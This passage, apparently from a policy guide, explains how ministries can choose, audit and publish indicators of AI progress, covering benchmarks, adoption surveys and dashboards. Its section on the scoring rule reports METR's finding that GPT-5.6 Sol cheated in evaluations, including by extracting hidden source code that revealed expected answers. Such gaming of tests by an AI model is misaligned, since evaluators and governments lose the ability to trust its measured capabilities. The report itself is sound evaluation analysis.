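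OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. This figure measures demand rather than results, because researchers can use agents more without discovering more.

Staff estimates have a similar weakness. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet Anthropic's models were improving at only 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own version of the Epoch index, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The gap may arise partly because staff exaggerate and partly because faster work on one part of a project leaves people waiting for another. A ministry should prefer the measure of model progress to staff estimates of their own productivity. Even the progress measure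 depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Adoption, productivity and employment

Adoption surveys help planners judge how quickly AI capability turns into economic change. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of businesses telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. But the survey question counts a firm that drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one that has automated its accounts department. AI companies' revenue helps fill this gap, because customers who rely more heavily on AI usually pay more. Anthropic's recent stock market listing should make its revenue easier to follow, since listed companies have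 to publish regular accounts.

Most ministries ultimately care about productivity and employment, but these respond to many things besides AI, including interest rates and trade. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues found no effect of AI in the aggregate statistics. Comparing occupations heavily exposed to AI with similar but less exposed ones would reveal an effect sooner than tracking national totals, where a sharp fall in a few occupations could go unnoticed.

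### When indicators disagree

In 2026 an official could have found an indicator to support almost any view of AI's pace. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the pace since 2024. AISI's cyber results were ahead of trend, Anthropic's internal progress had nearly doubled in speed, and the share of American firms using AI had grown by four percentage points.

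These findings are compatible, because cyber ability can grow faster than general ability and firms can be slow to adopt systems that are improving quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models can argue that its rate of progress has barely changed apart from one step up, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

Two indicators that are supposed to measure the same thing can conflict. According to METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance in late 2025 of completing tasks that take people more than five hours. Almost a year later, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of research tasks that take two to four hours. This gap fits Naam's objection that real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR agrees that it is messier. METR also measures task length by timing people who are new to the project,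 and they take longer than an experienced researcher would.

OpenAI's results may be closer to METR's in growth rate than in level. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, within the range of METR's own estimates. The 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes to 16. Two success rates are very little data for a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation. Still, the result would explain why Naam, who looks at 80% success, sees slow progress where METR sees rapid growth. Agents may be getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones, and employers care a great deal about dependability.

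### A short list for a small team

A ministry with one or two people on this work could follow five indicators and review them every quarter. Computing capacity is not among them because its main effect on capability appears in the Epoch index, although an energy ministry would put it first. METR's time horizon is worth checking when it changes, but its level is too uncertain to follow closely. The OECD scales are most useful when someone claims to have built AGI.

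- **The Epoch Capabilities Index.** It covers many tests and allows comparison over several years, so it is the simplest check on whether general progress is speeding up.
- **AISI's cyber results.** Security measures need the earliest warning, and AISI can often test models before the public has them.
- **Unaided success on OpenAI's research tasks.** This bears directly on whether AI will speed up its own development, which is where the forecasts differ most. The figures are the company's own, so the team should read them alongside any new assessment by METR.
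- **The share of firms using AI, from the national statistical office.** It describes the ministry's own country, and a question repeated in the same words shows whether businesses are catching up with the technology. If the office can add a question, it should ask how much of the firm's work involves AI.
- **Employment and pay in exposed occupations, compared with similar occupations that are less exposed.** This gives the least warning, but it measures the harm that a labour ministry would have to respond to.

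## Checking that an indicator can be audited

The publishers of the five indicators on that list range from a national statistical office to a company reporting on its own research. Before relying on any figure, a ministry should find out whether anyone outside the organisation that produced it could check it. Outside checks matter even when everyone involved is honest. In 2026, one careful evaluator published estimates for a single model that differed by a factor of more than twenty, and some widely quoted tests turned out to have mistakes in a large share of their questions.

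### Six tests

An auditor should apply these tests in order, because if an indicator fails an early test, the later ones are often meaningless. For example, a margin of error is of little use if the publisher keeps changing what it counts.

1. **Fixed definition.** The publisher states what it counts and keeps the wording the same.
2. **Accessible data.** An outsider can obtain the underlying records, if necessary in confidence.
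3. **Repeatable method.** A second team that followed the published steps would get about the same figure.
4. **Independent measurer.** The measurer has no stake in the result, and the company under examination cannot block publication.
5. **Stated error.** The publisher gives a margin of error and names the mistakes that the margin leaves out.
6. **Recorded revisions.** The publisher keeps old figures and explains when and why it changed them.

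Few AI indicators pass all six tests, and failing one is not always a reason to drop an indicator. Questions used to test AI models usually have to stay secret, because models can learn published answers during training, but a publisher can still let outside reviewers inspect them in confidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that organisations outside the leading AI companies keep some question sets under strict access controls and refresh others every month. The OECD scales do poorly on the third test because many ratings rest on expert judgement, and a second group of experts might judge differently.

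### When the question changes

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services". When it changed the wording to "in any business function", the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the original wording was meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old question confused respondents, since a software company might not think of itself as producing goods. Ramp publishes a competing measure of adoption, but its criticism is reasonable.

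Most of the jump came from the new wording. Adoption was around 9% in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) calculates that the old measure grew by 68% in the year to September. At that rate, the old measure would have reached about 11% by mid-November, so roughly seven of the nine percentage points in the rise to the new figure of 18% come from the new wording. An official who compared the two figures would have thought that adoption had doubled in a few months.

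An auditor could establish exactly what changed and when, because the Census Bureau published both wordings. To measure the effect of the change precisely, the bureau would have to put both questions to similar firms in the same weeks. Comparisons with other countries are a poor substitute. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* used the relationship between the two kinds of adoption in Europe to estimate that 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose, but the bureau's broader question produced a figure about half as large.

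The later rise from 18% to 22% was measured with the new wording throughout, so it does not have this problem. A reader still needs to know which group the percentage describes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Neither number is the share of workers who use AI. Allen cites a separate survey of individuals in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work.

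### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

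| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. On METR's trend since 2024, with a doubling every 89 days, that is more than thirteen months of progress. If a government had promised to act when the time horizon reached a working week of 40 hours, the scoring rule could have determined whether that condition was met.

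An auditor with the transcripts could check which attempts involved cheating and recalculate all three figures. But the transcripts would not show whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly, which a reader needs to know to choose between the figures. Discarding the cheating attempts does not help much, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, and based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess one model, but an official should not use the conclusion as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR assumed that it had.

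The evaluation also only partly passes the fourth test. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says these staff changed none of its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Accepting these terms gave METR access to information that most outsiders never see, so a ministry should prefer this kind of evaluation to none, but it should also ask what the company was entitled to remove.

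### When the test set-up decides the result

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules itself. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's publisher, ARC Prize, released two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, along with results at six levels of reasoning effort.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model keeps as it works. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

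Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued for its features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The paper reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Without these settings, the model had to interpret each game afresh after every move, which is not how OpenAI's customers normally use it. ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows fair comparisons between companies, and that it expects a future AGI to solve the games through that interface.

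To follow progress over time, a ministry should test every model with the same harness. To judge what someone could do with a model today, it should use the best score from any harness that person could use, because an attacker would choose the most effective one.

A widely reported comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had published this comparison too. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%.

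An auditor could catch this mistake in minutes, because ARC Prize labels the harnesses and publishes its testing code. Repeating the main result would be harder, because it uses games that are not public and the standard run cost about $26,000. An auditor also couldn't read the private reasoning that OpenAI's features preserve. ARC Prize's table gives no margins of error, although one result suggests they might be large. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and only 17.5% with low effort. A few repeated runs would show whether this difference was real or due to chance.

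### Mistakes in the tests themselves

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly secret. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Anyone can check this percentage from the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 147 of the original 350.

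The changelog is a good example of a recorded revision, but outsiders cannot check the corrections because only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. FrontierMath is also not fully independent, since OpenAI helped pay for it and has exclusive access to part of it. An auditor could test whether this access helps OpenAI's models by comparing their scores on that part with their scores on the rest, then doing the same for other companies' models. It would be suspicious if only OpenAI's models did unusually well on OpenAI's part.

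A test score can depend on who runs the test, even when the questions are the same. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI had reported 32% for its model o3-mini on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI reported 11%.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that involve fixing software bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a program that fixed the bug could still fail.

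The 59% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. About 82 of those were flawed, which is 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, so even a model that could solve every sound task might have fallen short of that.

Anthropic's reported score of 93% for Claude Mythos is harder to explain. If Anthropic used the same tasks and tests, the model must have passed at least 47 of the flawed ones. It might have guessed the missing requirements or seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. An outside auditor could repeat those memory tests, but only the companies could search their training data to find out how much each model had seen.

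OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and also competes on it, so its decision to abandon the test needs outside support. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* offers some, since it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" after earlier estimating an error rate of only 5–10%. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. This estimate is uncertain, because the AI-assisted review found problems in 27.4% of tasks and the human engineers found them in 34.1%.

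Flawed tests can make AI look much worse than it is. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined answers to three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources. They blamed the benchmark or its automatic grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in the other four. Removing bad questions and fixing the grading raised average scores by 46 percentage points.

An audit that begins with a model's failures will mostly find mistakes that lower scores. To find mistakes that raise scores, auditors must also examine the model's successes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain software used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed solutions that had passed its tests, and would have rejected many of them. A ministry commissioning an audit should ask for a random sample of both passes and failures.

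### Figures that only the company can check

Companies sometimes change published results without leaving a record. TNW reports that a *Fortune* journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it made something up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the set-up and the run. Epoch AI handled a similar problem better in February 2026, when an improved harness raised its SWE-bench Verified scores. It numbered the new version, retested important models and noted the change in its log.

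Two Stanford researchers also found that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions its hallucination test contained. Without this number, nobody can tell whether 4.2% and 2% are meaningfully different. With 500 independent questions, sampling error alone would give the 4.2% figure a margin of about ±1.8 percentage points. With 10,000, the margin would be about ±0.4 points.

Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development gives a figure that is much more relevant to AGI and much harder to audit. It reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic discloses that Claude models made the ratings. An outsider can judge whether the definition of "leads" is sensible, but cannot check the ratings without seeing the work.

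The audit could be small. Anthropic could let outside researchers draw 200 pieces of work at random and rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. If they also found that Claude led 26%, their margin of error would be about six percentage points, which is enough to show whether the true figure was closer to 26% or 10%. They should also re-rate work from February using the same instructions, because a change in how raters judged the work could look like a change in the work. Even then, the auditors could disagree about what counts as leading a project, and their findings would not show how much faster research was going because Claude led some of it.

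Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies. The argument is correct, though it is convenient for Anthropic, which controls such evidence. It is a good reason to let outsiders examine that evidence.

### Who can obtain the data

AI companies have little reason to share these records if their competitors do not. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on standard measures of research automation, either through voluntary commitments or with a government's help. Some governments can also use the law to require companies to share the records.

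The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. It can require a company to hand over documents and other information. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

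The Commission has these powers to check compliance with the Act, not to produce statistics. To ask for Anthropic's research ratings, it would have to explain how they relate to a duty under the Act, such as managing serious risks. The powers may not cover work on a model that the company has not yet put on the market. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so it might verify a figure without being able to publish the evidence, and other governments would have to trust its conclusion.

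American rules offer less for now. Illinois will start requiring audits of AI developers in 2028, too late for a decision in 2027. California adopted a law on AI auditors in 2026. Before relying on either law, an official should check what it requires auditors to examine. An audit could check whether a company follows its safety procedures without verifying the figures it publishes about research automation.

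The White House accord is voluntary, so a company could legally refuse to give its external auditor the relevant records. Before using an audit done under the accord, a ministry should ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor could see, and whether the company could edit the findings.

A ministry without legal powers over AI companies can still negotiate access, as METR does. Many statistical offices can already require firms to answer surveys, so they could collect data on how businesses use AI without a new AI law.

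### Auditable does not mean relevant

The Census Bureau's adoption figure is useful for tracking adoption. Although it passes most of the six tests, planners can learn very little about AGI from it because it does not separate light use from heavy use.

Coding benchmarks have the same limitation. Even without its flawed tasks, SWE-bench Verified would mostly test small repairs. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's reviewers expected an experienced engineer who knew the software to finish 39% of the tasks within 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. They thought only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. A perfect score would be good evidence that AI can fix simple bugs, but weak evidence that it can run a long software project, let alone do most other cognitive work.

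ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to the question because it is meant to measure part of the gap between current AI and AGI. Astra scored 99.9% on it with one harness, but ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, so an auditor could confirm every number in the results and still have no evidence about whether Astra could manage a hospital budget.

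Anthropic's 26% figure has the opposite weakness. It is highly relevant, but outsiders cannot confirm it. A ministry that tracked only fully auditable indicators would miss some of the most important evidence about AGI. The ministry should keep tracking this figure but require independent support before basing an expensive or irreversible decision on it.

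## Putting forecasts and indicators on a public dashboard

A ministry that has chosen and checked its forecasts and indicators may want to publish them so that legislators, journalists and its own staff work from the same numbers. Several public dashboards already show some AGI forecasts and indicators. Most measure something real, but a hurried reader can easily mistake what they measure.

### What existing dashboards show

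METR's tracker charts the time horizons of public AI models. METR warns that the tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models, because its capacity is limited and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. At the start of September 2026, the newest entry was from 8 May, and Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were missing. A flat line at the end of the chart could therefore reflect delayed evaluations rather than slower AI progress.

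Epoch AI can add a model to its Epoch Capabilities Index once the model has four benchmark results. The index's page converts each score into expected results on individual benchmarks, which makes the scale easier to interpret. But developers can train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open models and the best closed ones, which matters to a government deciding whether to restrict open models.

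Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* and a chart on Poleg's website Old/New both take their figures directly from METR, so an official who finds the same curve on all three sites has found only one measurement.

Stanford University's AI Index is much broader. Its ninth edition, released on 13 April 2026, has nine chapters on subjects from technical performance to public opinion (AIhub, *2026 AI Index Report Released*, 2026). It is a good reference for the year it covers, but it is published only annually.

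The OECD runs an AI observatory with data on research, investment, jobs and national policies. OECD (2026) combines some of these data with new measures in the OECD.AI Index, which tracks countries' AI capabilities and how far they have carried out the OECD's recommendations. A country's score can therefore rise when it adopts a policy, even if AI itself has not improved. The OECD separately rates AI against human abilities on nine capability scales, and places current systems between levels 2 and 3 out of 5. It published these scales as a beta version, before it had a systematic procedure for updating them.

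The Metaculus page for a question about the first general AI system shows the median date, a range of dates around it and the number of forecasters. Most news reports include less. In 2023, The Decoder reported that Metaculus forecasters expected human-like AI by 2026, but that date came from the easier of the platform's two AGI questions. By July 2026, the median for that question, which is about "weakly general AI", had moved to August 2028.

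Personal countdown sites are the least informative, although they look the most precise. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* stood at 98% in July 2026, up from 94% a year earlier. The site gives a reason for each step, but the percentage is one person's judgement, and the site defines AGI first as a machine that performs like an average human and then as one that matches or beats any human in practically every field. Continuing at four points a year would put AGI in January 2027, but the remaining two points include assembling furniture, and the latest robot on the site succeeded in only 36% of its attempts to screw in a light bulb.

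Singularity Tracker's *ASI Progress Dashboard* is meant to update in real time, but in March 2026 its newest milestone was from 2025. Its "average benchmark score" is 66.7%, the same figure its list of milestones gives for one model, Grok 4, on one benchmark. It puts the computing capacity available for training AI at 3.2 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), but the British government counts 21 exaflops in the UK alone.

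That British figure comes from material published with the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) dashboard, which tracks progress on each action in the government's plan. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reports that the prime minister's data science team built the dashboard and that it showed 76% of the goals as done. The dashboard helps hold ministers to their promises, but it does not measure AI progress, since the share of completed goals could reach 100% in a year when AI did not improve.

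The UK government reports that computing capacity rose from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025. Its target for 2030 is 420, a twentyfold increase in five years, or about 1.8-fold a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it would grow nearly 400-fold in five years, so Britain could hit its target and still lag far behind that growth.

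### Separate panels

Forecasts and measurements belong in separate panels because readers should interpret changes in them differently. A new measurement is evidence about AI, but a forecast may change only because somebody has changed their mind. Singularity Tracker lists benchmark scores, computing capacity and a 59% "confidence" in superintelligence by 2030 on one page in much the same format, which makes the forecast look like another measurement.

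Some numbers are harder to classify as forecasts or indicators. A projection of METR's time horizon to 2028 belongs in the forecast panel, with the name of whoever made it. The OECD describes its measure of how exposed occupations are to AI as a forward-looking way to assess effects over the next five to ten years. Any statement about jobs in 2035 that relies on this measure belongs there too.

### Ranges instead of countdowns

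A countdown needs a single date, so it leaves out most of what the forecasters said. In February 2025, Metaculus gave a median of April 2030 for the first general AI system, with half the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By August, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was July 2032 and the middle half ran from November 2027 to December 2041. In those six months, a countdown clock would have gone from about five years to about seven. The two ranges overlap by more than ten years, so a reader shown both would have seen a modest shift in a very uncertain forecast. The number of forecasters grew from 1,499 to 1,741, so new participants may account for part of the change.

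Decimal places make false precision worse. On the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised* follows Metaculus' rules for settling the question and displays an expected year of 2,036.38, or mid-May 2036. That figure is also an average, so a few very late dates can pull it well past the median. A dashboard that put Manifold's 2036 next to Metaculus' 2032 without explaining that Manifold's figure is an average would exaggerate how much the two groups disagree.

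Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, they gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. These figures described the present or past, so the result is a good reason to put margins of error in the measurement panel but weaker evidence about forecasts of AGI.

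In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had people decide whether to salt roads. Those who received the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who received only a predicted temperature. But participants could also learn from how the weather turned out, and nobody planning for AGI has that kind of feedback.

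Readers can easily misjudge a probability that is given only in words. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) covered readers in 24 countries. The climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but many readers took it to mean a much lower one. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the intended one. A ministry that wants to call early AGI "unlikely" should therefore print "4–11%" in the same sentence.

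Pictures of ranges can mislead too. In *The advantages of predictive interval forecasts for non-expert users and the impact of visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) found that when a range for the next day's temperature appeared as a graphic, some people mistook it for the day's high and low. Similarly, a bar from 2027 to 2041 might suggest that AGI will arrive gradually over those years. A sentence is safer: "Forecasters give AGI an even chance of arriving between these dates, a one in four chance of coming earlier and a one in four chance of coming later or never."

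### What central banks learned from fan charts

In 1996 the Bank of England began to publish its inflation forecast as a fan of shaded bands, darkest in the middle, that widen into the future. The whole fan is meant to contain the outcome nine times out of ten. In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1%, far above the top of the fan published a year earlier. The size of the miss suggests that the Bank had not allowed enough for rare shocks, though one miss does not prove that the fan was too narrow, since one outcome in ten should fall outside it.

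*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts and publish alternative scenarios. Bernanke thought the charts had weak foundations, gave readers little information and got little public attention.

A fan chart for AGI would have an even weaker basis. The Bank could base the width of its bands on the errors in its past inflation forecasts, but AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts to use. An AGI fan chart would also give the impression that forecasters agree on one distribution. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree so much that a single fan covering both would describe neither group's view. A dashboard should list each group's probabilities separately for two or three dates.

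### Definitions beside the numbers

Someone who sees only a screenshot of a dashboard won't see definitions kept in a separate methods document. Stark Insider's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports that organisational adoption of AI has reached 88%. The US Census Bureau's figure for firms was around 20% at the time. Surveys of large organisations tend to produce much higher figures than surveys of all firms, because a company with thousands of employees is more likely to have someone using AI than a company with five. Without the definitions, an official could cite the first figure as evidence that businesses have embraced AI, or the second as evidence that they have ignored it.

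Growth rates have the same problem. The AI Index puts growth in computing power at 3.3-fold a year, while Negele and colleagues put growth in the computing power used in training at fivefold. Over three years, those rates produce a 36-fold and a 125-fold increase. Both can be right if total computing power and the computing power used in the largest training runs grow at different rates, but "AI computing power" would be too vague a label for either.

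Poleg's chart of time horizons is a good example because it appears with its definition, main caveat, date of the latest observation and expected frequency of updates. However, its one-line summary describes work that AI can complete "reliably", while the chart shows time horizons at a 50% success rate. Whoever writes the definition should also check the summary against it. The chart's stated update frequency is monthly, but METR does not publish monthly.

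### How quickly a published table ages

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues published a table of indicators that put the best models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. An official who copied the table into a briefing that month would have badly understated the best scores on both tests, even though the source was respectable. The FrontierMath scores also come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected it in June. A dashboard should therefore give the test version as well as the date.

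Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and they argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s. The April edition of the AI Index shows how an annual report can fall behind. Stark Insider's summary of it leads with a rise in SWE-bench scores from 60% to nearly 100%, seven weeks after OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well.

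One remedy is to give every row an expiry date, after which the dashboard greys it out. The date should depend on how fast the quantity changes. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 16 points a year, so a six-month-old value is about eight points too low. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, an eight-point rise means AI can handle tasks about three times as long. The share of American firms using AI rises by about three percentage points in six months, which would change few decisions. The capability score should therefore expire after three months, but the adoption figure could last six.

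### Keeping earlier editions

Epoch AI fits its index to all the data at once, so new data can change a model's score even when nobody has tested that model again. OpenAI's o1, for example, has 142.3 points in one of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in a later one. That difference is trivial, but Epoch AI says it may revisit the two reference models that set the scale, which could change every score.

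METR's revisions have been larger. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its tracker records the correction in a dated log. But the FAQ on the same page still gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the estimate from the old set of tasks. The larger set had raised that estimate to about three and a half hours in January, so a visitor could cite the same page for either figure.

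A ministry should save every edition of its dashboard at a permanent address, with a log of what changed and why. The log should include small changes, as Epoch AI's changelog for its database of AI models does. When a publisher revises a series, the dashboard should show the old and new versions together for the period they share, so that readers can see how much of a change comes from the revision. Old editions also help with accountability, because a parliamentary committee that asks in 2029 why a ministry acted in 2027 will need to see the figures the ministry had then.

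### What a composite score hides

Composite scores are appealing because they replace a page of numbers with one, but the choice of weights can decide whether the score goes up or down. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for example, ranks countries by combining 42 indicators in eight categories, and a panel of experts sets each category's weight (Campus Technology, *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking*, 2024).

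Suppose a ministry builds a "national AI readiness" score from two parts, the capability of the country's AI systems and their safety record, each marked out of 100. In one year, capability rises from 50 to 70, while safety falls from 60 to 30.

| Weighting | First year | Second year | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% capability, 30% safety | 53 | 58 | Up 5 |
| 30% capability, 70% safety | 57 | 42 | Down 15 |

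The score rises if capability has a weight above 60% and falls if the weight is lower. Depending on the weight chosen, a minister could use the same data to announce an improvement or a decline, and either announcement would leave out that the safety record had halved.

Such reversals can happen only when one part rises and another falls. If every part rises, the total rises whatever the weights, though the weights still affect how fast. A composite of AI benchmarks is therefore safer than a composite of capability, safety and policy. Epoch AI found that benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That supports combining them, but a model can still be outstanding at mathematics and mediocre elsewhere. Epoch AI therefore publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cyber skills,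 and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions a plan to let users choose their own set of benchmarks.

The British dashboard's 76% is also a composite. The UK government had met its commitments on 38 of 50 actions, and each action counts for 2% of the total, regardless of difficulty. One of the 50 is reforming the rules for text and data mining, which affect what material AI developers can train on. According to CMS, a law firm, work on that reform had not yet begun.

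### When a published number becomes a target

People try to improve the numbers they are judged by, and some do so without improving anything else. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, optimised for conversational style, to LM Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released, so the leaderboard would have misled anyone who used it to judge the public model.

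Governments face the same temptation to game their own figures. The UK reports that it has delivered a million AI courses since June 2025, as part of a plan to improve the skills of 10 million workers by 2030. A department under pressure could reach that goal with shorter and easier courses. The exaflop target would be easier to reach if performance were measured at lower numerical precision, because the same chips then perform many more calculations per second. The Vibrancy Tool counts AI legislation, so a country could improve its position by splitting one law into three.

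The best protection against manipulated figures is to pair each measure of activity with a result that is harder to fake. For example, a dashboard could show the number of courses delivered alongside the share of participants who pass an independent test. Each row should also list who can influence the number. A ministry should be especially careful with figures that trigger funding or new rules, because they give companies a reason to alter what they report. If a budget depended on one platform's median forecast date, people with an interest in the budget would also have a reason to enter forecasts that shift that date.

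### A specimen dashboard

The sample dashboard below shows what a small team could have published at the end of November 2026. It uses US adoption figures, which another country would replace with its own. The first panel contains only measurements.

| What it measures | Latest value | Date | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General capability:** highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 (150 in August 2025) | September 2026 | Epoch AI re-estimates old scores. The scale has no natural unit |
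| **Hacking:** share of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level tasks that models complete | About 50% (about 10% in early 2024) | December 2025 | Expired. The institute reported results ahead of its earlier trend in May 2026 |
| **AI research:** share of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided | 46% (23% in March) | October 2026 | The company's own figure, with no outside check |
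| **Adoption:** share of US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 22% (18% eight months earlier) | Mid-2026 | Counts light and heavy use alike. Not comparable with figures from before November 2025 |
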